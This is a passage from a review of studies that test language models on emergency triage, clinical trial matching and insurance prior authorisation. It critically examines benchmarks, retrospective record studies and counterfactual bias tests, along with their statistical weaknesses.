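Clinics already hold much of this information in their billing and scheduling systems, so Awan and Raza suggest that ordinary software should add it.

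They detected no clinical fabrications in the 135 letters, but they checked only five in detail by hand. Even if those five were a random sample, finding none would be consistent with fabrications in up to 45% of letters, at 95% confidence. The prompts also supplied every clinical fact, which made fabrication less likely. The rubric scores may also be slightly too high, because the manual audit looked for points the automatic scorer had wrongly withheld but not for points it had wrongly given.

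The scores also don't measure whether a model can make correct coverage decisions. Each letter argues for a treatment that the doctor has already chosen, and the rubric rewards a persuasive case, so a model could earn full marks for a letter about a patient who does not meet the insurer's policy. An insurer has to check the evidence against that policy and refuse requests that don't meet it. Awan and Raza did not submit any letters, so the study doesn't show whether high-scoring ones win more approvals.

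### Both sides of a request

χ-Bench, the simulator that Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether a model can carry out the whole process. It gives an AI agent (a language model that can operate software) a set of simulated clinic and insurer applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents.

In each task, the agent works through either the clinic's or the insurer's steps described earlier, taking the staff roles in turn. On the clinic's side, it must work out which documents the policy requires and judge whether those in the chart are sufficient. If not, it must ask the clinician for more evidence. The agent cannot revise a step after handing the case on.

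Each side has 25 tasks, and another 25 cover managing patients' care. An attempt passes only if the final records are correct and a language model acting as judge accepts the written work. The agent must cite the relevant section of the policy to pass the judge, so a sound decision without the citation can fail. Each agent tried every task three times. The table shows the share of attempts that passed and, in brackets, the share of tasks the agent passed all three times.

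| Model | Clinic's side | Insurer's side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% (16%) | 32.0% (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.0% (16%) | 17.3% (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.0% (20%) | 34.7% (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% (12%) | 41.3% (40%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.7% (4%) | 6.7% (0%) |

GPT-5.5 had the best result on the clinic's tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on the insurer's. Opus 4.6 was unusually consistent on the insurer's tasks, passing ten every time and failing 14 every time, so repeated attempts would have helped little. Chen and colleagues did not measure how people perform on the full set of tasks, and an experienced nurse might also fail some of them under all-or-nothing scoring.

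The ranking of the models is less certain than it appears in the table, because Claude Opus 4.7 helped write the cases and judged the results. When Chen and colleagues used another company's model as the judge, the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6, which includes the care-management tasks, fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, so Claude's lead shrank from 7.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

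Poor clinical reasoning was the most common cause of failure (35.4%) across all 30 combinations of model and agent software and all three kinds of task. Often the agent had the right evidence but applied a criterion wrongly. In another 23.3% of failures the agent never took a required final step, and in 15.6% it got stuck, ran out of time or refused to act. Misread policies accounted for 13.2%. Invented facts accounted for only 0.8%, so a check for fabrications, like the one on the letters, would miss nearly all of these failures.

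Chen and colleagues also had two GPT-5.5 agents handle 23 requests together, one as the clinic and one as the insurer. None passed, although GPT-5.5 had passed 30.4% of the same tasks when it played only the clinic. Much of that drop would be expected, since only about two requests would have passed if each side had succeeded independently at its usual rate. Most failed because the insurer's agent never completed the physician's decision. Five cases required a telephone call between the two doctors, and neither agent requested one.

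### Approving or denying

No published experiment appears to have compared language models' approve-or-deny decisions with those of physicians reviewing the same real requests. The Korean test checks whether models apply written rules, and its answer key follows the guideline even for some treatments that the insurer pays for in practice without requiring strict compliance. It also concerns a system that reviews claims after treatment. Clinicians reviewed χ-Bench's expected decisions, but its pass rates cover both the decision and the paperwork, so they do not show how often an agent wrongly approved or denied a request.

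In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o act as an insurer's medical reviewer in 19,900 simulated decisions. It had to approve one of two ways to repair the tongue after cancer surgery, a simple skin graft or a costlier transplant of tissue from the forearm. No physician judged the same cases, and Wu and colleagues deliberately left out the tumour details that surgeons use to choose, so neither answer was wrong. A nurse at an insurer could have held the request and asked for the missing details, but GPT-4o had to choose an operation. When Wu and colleagues added those details and a statement that the transplant should give better function, GPT-4o approved the transplant almost every time for most kinds of patient.

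## Tests on real patient records

After testing a model on invented cases, researchers usually run a retrospective test, which uses the records of past patients to show how well the model handles real hospital notes. They remove whatever staff wrote after the decision and give the model the rest. They then compare its answers with what staff decided at the time, what a panel of experts decides now, or what later happened to the patient. The test puts no patient at risk because it does not change anyone's care.

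Private records also reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers. Morrison and colleagues warn that models may have memorised public test sets. They also found that developers had trained most trial-matching models on synthetic, shortened or simplified data, which makes testing on full records more necessary.

The design has its own weaknesses. The model can't question the patient, and the record can include information added after the decision. Patients with usable records may not be typical, and the staff decisions used as reference answers contain errors. These studies also take a long time to publish, so many of the results below are for models that have since been replaced.

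### Matching patients to trials

In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, Claessens (2026) tested three models on 85 patients with advanced disease at a French cancer centre. A tumour board had discussed each patient between 2018 and 2023. Claessens paired each patient with the pancreatic cancer trials open at the time, usually about four, giving 341 pairs across 12 trials. Two oncologists judged each pair separately, with close agreement (kappa 0.83), and a third resolved disagreements. The models read the same tumour-board reports as the oncologists.

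| Model | Eligible pairs missed (of 180) | Ineligible pairs accepted (of 161) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 29 | 13 | 84% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 12 | 83% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 12 | 92% | 93% |

(The paper seems to print the two kinds of error under each other's headings. The counts match its percentages, and give every model the same 180 eligible pairs, only if the headings are swapped.)

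Mistral-7B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, missed the fewest eligible pairs. Claessens suggests that Mistral's training on French text helped. All three models' answers differed from the oncologists' more often when a criterion was long. The models had trouble judging whether a past illness still mattered, such as a recent condition that had resolved, but they rarely mistook a relative's cancer for the patient's own.

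This study counted a patient as eligible if nothing in their report, a short summary, ruled them out. The reports did not cover blood samples, life expectancy, contraception or consent, so Claessens removed those criteria. In six of the 12 trials, fewer than half of the inclusion criteria remained. If a report lacked the information to judge a remaining criterion, the oncologists and the models had to decide it in the patient's favour. The specificity therefore covers only exclusions that can be identified from the reports.

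This helps explain why 53% of the pairs were eligible. Callies and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 88% of patients screened by hand for phase III trials fail the criteria. If only 12% of pairs were eligible and Mistral kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 63% of its suggestions would be right, compared with 93% in the French sample. The oncologists spent 44.7 hours on the screening and the models about three, not counting any time spent checking the models' answers.

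Callies and colleagues, several of whom work at the recruitment company Inato, tested their tool on unsorted patient files rather than summaries prepared by a doctor, such as tumour-board reports. Half of the files were at least 12 pages long. In a sample of 1,000 pages, 46% contained tables, graphs, pictures or handwriting, which software often garbles when it converts a page to text, so the tool treats each page as an image. For each criterion, it finds the most relevant pages and uses a model to classify the patient as eligible, ineligible or impossible to judge from the file.

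Research staff at 30 American sites tested the tool on 485 patients and 36 trials, producing 7,021 judgements on individual criteria. For 28% of these judgements, the reference answer was that the patient's file lacked enough information. The tool was 87% accurate overall, compared with 93% on the public n2c2 records.

When the tool found that a patient met an inclusion criterion or was clear of an exclusion criterion, its answer matched the reference answer almost every time, but when it found that an exclusion criterion applied, the two matched only 59% of the time. The staff's suspected reluctance to rule patients out may explain part of this gap, and so may the way Callies and colleagues obtained the reference answers. Staff saw the tool's answer before confirming or correcting it, so they had little reason to recheck an answer that kept a patient in. If staff gave only an overall verdict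 on a patient, Callies and colleagues inferred some of the answers on single criteria from that verdict. To find out how many of the tool's favourable answers were wrong, someone who had not seen its output would have to reread the files.

The study has no sensitivity or specificity for whole patients because it lacked a workable rule for combining the single judgements. Five of the 30 sites supplied 86% of the labels. Staff took about nine minutes per patient on average. Callies and colleagues describe this as an 80% improvement, but their baseline was a 50-minute average from a 2012 study, not the same staff working without the tool.

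A smaller comparison, presented at the American Association for Cancer Research's 2026 meeting, is harder to interpret. *Evaluation of large language models for automated clinical trial matching in oncology* (Desai, McNeeley and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models 19 common eligibility questions, using the records of patients with known trial matches. Two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family did well on facts that records usually state, such as age and whether a tumour is measurable. The other four gave poorer answers and could not reply coherently in a fixed format.

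Desai and colleagues report a kappa above 0.8 for clearly documented criteria, but this appears to measure agreement between models, which can make the same mistakes. Where the records were incomplete, the larger gpt-oss model was more confident than the smaller one, which is an advantage only if it was also right more often. The abstract doesn't report the number of patients, sensitivity or specificity, so it supports little beyond the finding that some open models can't do the task at all.

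### Choosing the sicker of two patients

Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) reported an early study of triage on real records in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*. They drew 10,000 pairs of visits from a set of 251,401 visits at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 read both patients' histories and chose the more urgent patient, which is an easier task than a nurse's. Its choice matched the ESI levels in 89% of pairs. On a subset of 500 pairs, it scored 88%, and a resident physician who read the same text scored 86%.

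Choosing the more urgent of two patients is easier than assigning a level. A random guess is right half the time, compared with a fifth of the time on a five-level scale. Williams and colleagues left out pairs with equal levels, so one patient was always more urgent. They also used equal numbers of all ten possible combinations of levels, only four of which pair neighbouring levels. GPT-4 was right on 92% to 100% of pairs two or more levels apart, but on only 68% to 86% of neighbouring pairs. When they weighted the results by how often each combination occurs among real visits, accuracy fell to 83%.

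Comparing two patients also doesn't require a threshold. A model can correctly judge that a man with chest pain is sicker than a woman with a sprained wrist and still rate both one level too low. The 89%, like an AUROC, measures only ranking, but a department needs accurate levels to decide who can wait.

Williams and colleagues thought the model's only significant weakness was in separating levels 4 and 5, which they considered unlikely to matter clinically. However, its next lowest score, 75%, was for separating levels 2 and 3, where a nurse decides whether a patient is at high risk. The histories came from physicians' notes, some of which may contain facts that nobody knew at triage.

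### Assigning a level

Larger studies have mostly contradicted the speculation by Williams and colleagues that models might do even better at assigning ESI levels. Their reasoning was that the scale is an algorithm and models are trained to follow instructions.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the notes from 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, where physicians carry out triage. DeepSeek agreed best with the physicians, with a weighted kappa of 0.467, and GPT-5 in its instant mode did worst, at 0.176. The best raw accuracy was 61.7%. On average, the models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had. (The abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 about the same kappa as DeepSeek, but the results section gives it 0.402.)

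These scores exclude unusable answers, such as referrals to clinics that don't exist. The researchers discarded 9.6% of DeepSeek's answers as unusable. A working system needs an answer for every patient, and counting that many discarded answers as errors would reduce an accuracy of 61.7% to about 56%. The notes may also have given the models an unintended clue, because physicians mostly skipped vital signs for patients who were plainly not very ill. A missing blood pressure reading therefore suggested a low level.

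*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used all 16,107 visits by adults who walked into a German university emergency department over five months. Including every walk-in prevented the researchers from choosing convenient cases, but the sample left out people who arrived by ambulance. Agreement between the models' and nurses' triage levels, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The highest agreement came only with a prompt that took the model through the assessment in structured steps.

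Benning and colleagues conclude that such prompts matter more than a model's size or design. This may partly explain the low scores in Thessaloniki, where Nedos and colleagues used one fixed prompt to ask for the ESI level, the right clinic and an admission forecast. But the two studies also differ in their patients, models and reference answers.

The German study also found two problems that kappa does not measure. When the researchers repeated the test, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases, so a patient's priority could depend on which run the nurse saw. The models were also overconfident. Their stated confidence differed from their rate of agreement with the nurses by an average of 10 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model.

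The Hong Kong system that looks up guideline sections and similar past cases before it answers had the highest agreement. Wong and Wong tested it on 236 visits from 2023. Two senior nurses supplied the reference answers using only what was known at triage, and a third settled disagreements. The system had a weighted kappa of 0.902 and an accuracy of 80.2%. Without the look-up step, the same model had a weighted kappa of 0.801 and an accuracy of 54.2%.

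The choice of patients probably raised both kappas. Wong and Wong included extra patients from the rare categories, so the two most urgent categories made up 19.5% of the sample, and weighted kappa tends to be higher when patients are spread more widely over the scale. Wong and Wong also compare the system's 0.902 with the 0.887 agreement between the two nurses. That comparison favours the system, because a consensus removes some individual errors and so is easier to match than another person's ratings.

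When Wong and Wong grouped the five categories into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, the full system under-triaged three patients and the plain model four. Their published rates show that the full system rated three immediate patients as urgent, and urgent patients typically wait about 32 minutes. The plain model recognised all 46 immediate patients, but it labelled 86 patients as immediate in total. It also rated four urgent patients as non-urgent, which typically means a wait of about four hours. The look-up step cut over-triage from 68 patients to 30, and a hospital would have to decide whether that benefit justifies delaying three people who needed immediate care.

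Wong and Wong also checked what later happened to 226 of the patients. They classed 130 as serious cases, including anyone who was admitted or needed substantial treatment such as intravenous drugs. The system had rated 124 of these 130 patients urgent or immediate, while the nurses on duty had rated 117 that way. The system raised 19 false alarms and the nurses raised 18. This comparison does not depend on anyone's opinion of the triage, so it is encouraging evidence that the system could catch patients whom nurses underrate.

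The study provides much less evidence about the most dangerous cases. Only 13 patients fell into the most severe group, and the nurses and both versions of the software rated all of them urgent or immediate. With so few patients, the software's true miss rate in this group could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The analysis also left out ten people who went home before anyone saw them.

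### Interviewing a patient reconstructed from a record

In all of these studies, a nurse or doctor had already asked the questions. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) also tries to test the interview, by turning 4,041 real emergency visits into simulated conversations. One language model plays the clinician and is given the patient's age, vital signs and some earlier records. Another plays the patient and is given the symptoms, medicines and history. A checking step links each fact the simulated patient reveals to an entry in the original record, to prevent invented symptoms.

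Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, each model interviewed the same simulated patients for up to ten rounds, and the researchers counted how many of each patient's facts it obtained. In the second, every model read the same finished conversations and predicted the ESI level recorded at the real visit. The table shows five of the 11 models. Under-triage means predicting a less urgent level than the one recorded.

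| Model | Facts obtained in ten rounds | Weighted kappa | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.517 | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.400 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 58.1% | 0.411 | 46.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.7% | 0.124 | 40.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.052 | 62.1% |

GLM-4.7-Flash obtained the most facts but was the worst at judging urgency from a finished conversation. A model that gathers facts well may not judge urgency well, so a hospital would need to test both skills. Even the models that gathered facts best obtained little more than half of those about past illnesses and medicines.

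The under-triage rates look alarming beside the Greek results, where the models tended to over-triage. Part of the difference may arise because the models here read only the conversation, which leaves out many facts in the record and everything the nurse could see. The recorded triage levels are also imperfect. If nurses over-triage 28.9% of patients, as Sax and colleagues found in California, some predictions counted as under-triage may be more accurate than the recorded levels.

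Neither explanation accounts for large errors as well. Zhu and colleagues define severe under-triage as predicting level 4 or 5 for a patient whom staff had rated 1 or 2. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer errors of several levels than some of the open models. MedGemma had no severe under-triage, but only because it never assigned level 4 or 5.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence is lower when it makes a severe error. If it is, a hospital could send low-confidence cases to a nurse. For most of the models with enough severe errors to compare, average confidence was about the same on severe errors as on correct answers, or higher. It was lower on severe errors for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The result for these two models is more encouraging than the psychiatric test in which chatbots stated high confidence in every missed emergency. However, a lower average does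 not show how many severe errors would fall below a given cut-off, or how many correct answers a nurse would also have to review.

### Selection bias and overfitting in Lille

A high score can also come from an unusual sample or from a model that has memorised its training cases. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) acknowledges both problems in its study at the university hospital in Lille. The best tool, which combined a French language model with decision trees, reportedly agreed with a panel of emergency physicians on 90.0% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the triage nurses.

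The sample contains 657 of the department's 73,236 visits during the seven-month study, or 0.9%. The tool needed a recording of the triage conversation. Fewer than ten nurses volunteered to make recordings, and they did so only when feasible. Lansiaux expects that this excluded many patients who needed immediate help, were confused, did not speak the nurse's language, or arrived during chaotic shifts.

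This is selection bias, meaning that the patients in the sample differ systematically from the patients the tool would be used on. The included patients were similar to the rest in average age and sex, but their cases were slightly less urgent, and only four were in the most urgent class. Recording thousands more patients in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

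Overfitting means that a model memorises its training cases instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. Lansiaux trained the tool, whose language model had 137 million adjustable values, on 526 patients and tested it on another 131. Accuracy reached 100% on the training patients but stayed at about 50% on the test patients.

The headline 90.0% probably includes cases the tool had memorised, although Lansiaux states that the results come from the patients kept back. Scores of 100% on four-fifths of the sample and 50% on the remaining fifth average exactly 90%. The reported sensitivity for urgent patients was also calculated from 90 people, the number in the whole sample, whereas the group kept back contained only about 19. The 50% is therefore a better estimate of how the tool would do with a new patient.

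The comparison with nurses is also doubtful. According to the results, the nurses were within one level of the panel for 49.8% of patients, which would mean they differed by more than one level for about 330 patients. Elsewhere, the paper reports only 47 such patients. Lansiaux concludes that the tool needs validation in other hospitals and prospective tests before anyone uses it.

### The pooled result for triage

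Ashour and El-Banna (2026) systematically reviewed 27 studies of triage technology from 2010 to 2025. Four of the studies tested how well a tool identified adults in emergency departments who would deteriorate or need critical care, with a pooled AUROC of 0.874. This evidence appears to come mainly from numerical models, like those of Raita and colleagues, so the figure doesn't show how well language models perform.

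The 95% confidence interval, 0.845 to 0.898, describes the uncertainty about the average across such studies. The prediction interval, 0.803 to 0.922, is more useful to a hospital considering a tool because it estimates where the result of a new, similar study would fall. This interval is wider because the four studies differed far more than chance would explain. With only four studies, it is a rough guide.

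Four studies in the review also compared an AI model directly with conventional triage, and the AI model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. Ashour and El-Banna warn that a good AUROC does not establish that a tool is better at the thresholds clinicians use, improves patients' outcomes, or is ready for use. Many of the studies reported calibration poorly or did not test the model at another hospital.

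The review's projection shows how much the threshold matters. Under assumed thresholds and rates of illness, the review estimates that AI would avoid 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and add 45 to 120 false alarms. If the two low figures go together and the two high figures do too, that is three or four extra false alarms for each extra case found. The neural network that Raita and colleagues tested raised about 17 for each extra case. A hospital that planned its staffing around the review's projection could face far more false alarms than it expected.

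### The missing studies of prior authorisation

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of prior authorisation. Most public evidence from real requests consists of totals, such as the counts of denials, appeals and reversals from KFF and the HHS inspector general. These totals show what insurers decided but include no files for a model to read.

Insurers hold most of the data such a study would need. By the end of the process that Chen and colleagues describe, an insurer has the request, the documents the clinic sent, the policy it applied, its reviewers' decisions and the letter explaining the outcome. It also has the result of any appeal, and payment records that show whether it later paid for the treatment or for an emergency admission. A researcher with access to these files could ask a model and a panel of physicians to judge each request without seeing the original decision,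 and could include denials that nobody appealed. The researcher could then measure wrongful approvals and wrongful denials separately.

Insurers publish rates but not case files, and the rates that Medicare Advantage plans now have to publish don't show what part software played. Insurers and their suppliers may have tested language models on their own archives, but they do not seem to have published results that outsiders can check. Privacy is an obstacle, but hospitals face it too, and the hospitals in the studies above allowed research on records after removing names and other identifying details. An insurer being sued over its denials presumably has another reason to keep its files private.

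Clinics could supply part of the evidence, since they keep copies of their requests and the insurers' replies. But they rarely see the reviewers' notes, and one clinic's requests would be a selected sample, like one hospital's patients.

Later outcomes rarely show whether a denied treatment was needed, so a study of past pre-authorisation requests would have to rely mainly on physicians' independent judgements.

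## Tests that change one detail about the patient

Tests on real records can show that a model makes more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others, but seldom why. *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model* (Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik, 2026) compared ChatGPT's ratings with those of staff for 1,960 visits to a Turkish emergency department. ChatGPT was more likely to rate a case as less urgent than staff did if the patient was older, injured or diabetic. The model may handle these patients badly, but they may also have vaguer symptoms, or the staff may have noticed something missing from the data.

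A counterfactual test avoids this problem by using the same patient twice. Researchers keep the clinical facts fixed, change one detail, such as sex, race, housing or a label like "frequent visitor", and count how often the decision changes. They don't need a reference answer, because if the detail should make no difference, a consistent change is a fault whichever answer was right.

### One pair, and 9,346 of them

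Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built such pairs from records from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. In an invented case in their format, Keisha is a 59-year-old woman with chest pain, a heart rate of 96, blood pressure of 148/88, 18 breaths a minute and blood oxygen of 97%. She takes tablets for high blood pressure. The second version replaces "woman" with "man" and "Keisha" with a man's name common in the same racial group, and changes nothing else. If a model rates the woman ESI level 3 and the man level 2, the pair counts as a change against women.

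The result from one such pair could be due to chance, so Young and Matthews tested 9,346 pairs on five models. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from their published rates and ratios.

| Model | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Rating differed with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
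| GPT-4.1 Nano | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

The last column is the most useful for interpreting the others because it compares the two versions of each case with the name, age and sex removed. The two texts should then be identical, so any remaining difference in the ratings is presumably random variation in the model's answers. Nemotron changed its rating in 43.8% of the original pairs, by far the highest rate, but it did so even more often once those details were removed. Its high rate is therefore poor evidence of sex bias, and so is Mistral's. Young and Matthews had set 5% as the limit of random variation for every model, which looks far too low for three of the five.

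DeepSeek's overall rate is also no higher than its random variation, but its changes went against women 2.15 times as often as against men (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). Random changes should go against both equally often. Removing the identifying details eliminated the imbalance. In chest pain cases, 91 changes went against women and 10 against men.

Another control changed only the first name, for instance from Keisha to Aaliyah, both names of Black women. DeepSeek's rating changed in 9.9% of cases, almost equally often in each direction. Ratings changed nearly as often in this control as when the patient was changed between a woman and a man, so the frequency of changes alone is not enough to show bias.

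### Labels that move a sick patient down the queue

These pairs can't show which of the two ratings was right. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas addressed this by using patients' later outcomes, according to the center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). From Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess emergency records, they formed pairs in which both patients had looked about equally ill on arrival but only one later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose which patient to see first. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the patient who would deteriorate well over half the time.

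The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches with every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Both figures are for the worst combination of model and hospital, and results varied a lot between models.

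Stigmatising phrases caused more harmful switches than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Alexander describes the two phrasings as versions of the same idea, but the published examples also differ in content. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin that day has different medical risks from someone stable on treatment, including overdose and infection. If anything, those risks are a reason to see the patient sooner, so the switches still look like mistakes, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. A cleaner test would state the same fact in both tones, for example "injects heroin, last use today" and "heroin abuser, shot up today".

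### One extra line in a child's notes

Aljohani and colleagues asked ten open models to assign ESI levels to 352 children's emergency visits. They added one line to the notes, such as "uninsured" or "requires interpreter at triage", and compared each model's rating with its rating for the original notes. They instructed the models to ignore such information. Before making these changes, they ran every model five times on the original notes and dropped one that gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of cases.

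The larger models often changed their ratings. GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 41% of tests, with equal shares becoming more and less urgent. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 16% of tests, and a version that Aljohani and colleagues had trained on triage cases did so in 5.3%. The table gives some of the results for the Qwen model without the triage training.

| Line added to the notes | Less urgent | More urgent |
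|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| No recent emergency visits | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Several recent emergency visits | 19.3% | 6.0% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and hospital stay | 1.7% | 14.2% |

The two housing lines changed the rating almost equally often but in opposite directions, which a single total would hide. A test should also compare two values of a detail, not just one value with no mention of it, because even a harmless-looking value can change the rating. Adding "stable housing" made the model rate nearly a fifth of the children as less urgent.

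These results differ from the UT Southwestern pattern. Here a psychiatric history raised a child's priority, and several recent visits had about the same effect as none. The two studies used different patients, phrases and tasks, and probably different models. A hospital therefore can't assume that a label found harmful or harmless in one test will have the same effect in its own software.

With the trained version, the largest effect came from a line about a busy night or weekend shift, which lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.5% for a weekday. The model probably hadn't learned to ration care when a department is full, because a line saying that the department was crowded lowered the rating in only 6.0% of cases, while a line saying it was quiet did so in 9.9%.

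A model could pass this kind of test by ignoring everything added to the notes, so Aljohani and colleagues also added facts that should matter. When they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, the trained model raised the urgency every time. When they added severe breathing difficulty with low blood oxygen, it did so in 92.6% of cases.

### Race and sex in combination

An earlier University of Pennsylvania study, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025), tested race and sex together. The researchers wrote 12 versions of each patient, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they removed patients whose data were mostly missing, they had 2,280 cases. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, all of which have since been replaced.

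The largest gap was in GPT-4o-mini, which rated Native Hawaiian women two-thirds of a level more urgent than White men with the same illnesses (an average ESI level of 2.38 against 3.05). Testing race and sex separately would have missed part of this, because the difference between men and women varied by race. Lee and colleagues note that these differences run opposite to the usual disparities in healthcare, and they don't know the cause.

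Some of the statistically significant differences were tiny. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the averages for the most and least favoured racial groups differed by 0.06 of a level.

Other researchers have also found that models treat disadvantaged patients as more urgent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a test by Omar and colleagues of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the comparison group. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as for other groups, with no clinical reason. Such errors can cause harm, since unnecessary procedures carry risks.

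Researchers can also use the method to audit human decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a language model to imitate the triage decisions recorded at a Bordeaux hospital, then swapped the patients' sex. It found consistent differences between the sexes, but warns that the results describe the records. To draw conclusions about bedside care, researchers would first have to review the charts, check the ratings against outcomes, or have clinicians re-triage the cases without knowing the original decision.

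### Tests that found no effect

Several tests found no effect of race or sex, or no consistent one. In the UT Southwestern study, adding a patient's race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harmful switches. This is fairly strong evidence given the number of comparisons, although there could still be a real effect in one model that doesn't appear in the others. Lee and colleagues' results show no significant effect of race, sex or the combination for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini, although they write that every model showed some significant bias.

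Small tests deserve less weight. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, researchers added "White" or "Black" to 45 written cases. Lee and colleagues cite a 45-case study, apparently this one, as finding that demographic details did not affect performance. Even if none of the 45 answers had changed, the true rate of change could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect of race or sex, but this is similarly weak evidence because the estimate for race was so imprecise.

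### When the detail matters medically

The main objection to these tests is that some of the details they change are clinically relevant. Abdominal pain in a 30-year-old woman, but not in a man, may come from an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding. A model that always gave both patients the same rating would do well on a counterfactual test but badly in an emergency department. Lee and colleagues accept that sex can justify different decisions, but they treat any change as bias because the ESI guidelines contain no rules based on race or sex. That assumption is workable for an audit, but it isn't always medically correct.

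The objection also limits the obvious remedy of hiding the details from the model. Hiding name, age and sex nearly eliminated the changes in Gemini 3 Flash's ratings, and its agreement with nurses barely fell (weighted kappa 0.598 to 0.584). But age is clearly relevant to triage, and a hospital would have to decide what else to remove. Instructing the model is less reliable than hiding details. When Young and Matthews told the models to disregard demographics, GPT-4.1 Nano changed its rating in 38.1% of pairs, up from 9.9%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the differences that Lee and colleagues found in older models, but in Young and Matthews' test it made four out of five models change their ratings more often.

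In a better design, clinicians are asked before the test which details can justify a different urgency rating for each complaint, and in which direction. For example, the risk of ectopic pregnancy is a reason to rate women with abdominal pain as more urgent, but DeepSeek's changes on abdominal pain disadvantaged women 2.41 times as often as they disadvantaged men. Chest pain is harder to judge, since men are more likely than women of the same age to have coronary disease. That could justify part of the 91-to-10 gap, but hardly all of it.

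Aljohani and colleagues treat race, language, insurance and housing as irrelevant unless they change the clinical picture. They analyse other details separately, such as a recent hospital stay or an ambulance crew's advance warning. Concerns about a child's safety at home made the untrained Qwen model raise the urgency in 33% of cases. Many nurses would do the same, so it would be wrong to count those changes as bias.

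Patient outcomes can help researchers judge how much a disputed detail should matter, but only if they study patients who really have it. Suppose a frequent visitor and another patient look equally ill, and the frequent visitor is the one who deteriorates in 30% of such pairs. A model that always ranked the frequent visitor second would be right 70% of the time. But if researchers add the label only to patients they already know deteriorated, every switch in ranking it causes will count as harm. The UT Southwestern results therefore show that a label can override signs of danger, but not how much weight a model should give it. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of real frequent visitors with those of other patients who had similar symptoms and vital signs.

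Even that comparison can mislead. If staff take frequent visitors less seriously, they may send fewer of them to intensive care, and the group will then look healthier in the records than it is. A hospital may also decide that a detail such as insurance status should never affect a patient's place in the queue, even if it predicts outcomes well.

### Trial matching and coverage decisions

Most of this work concerns triage, but the method also suits the other two decisions. For trial matching, Aljohani and colleagues cite EquityGuard, a 2025 method that adds social facts about patients to the model's input to detect and reduce unfair changes in the answer. Eligibility criteria state which ages and sexes a trial accepts, which makes it easier to judge whether changing those details should change a patient's eligibility. It is less clear how other details should affect recommendations. Homelessness,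 for example, might be a practical reason to rank a trial with weekly hospital visits lower, or a reason to offer help with transport and leave the ranking unchanged. A test should record whether a suitable trial dropped off the part of the list that clinicians read.

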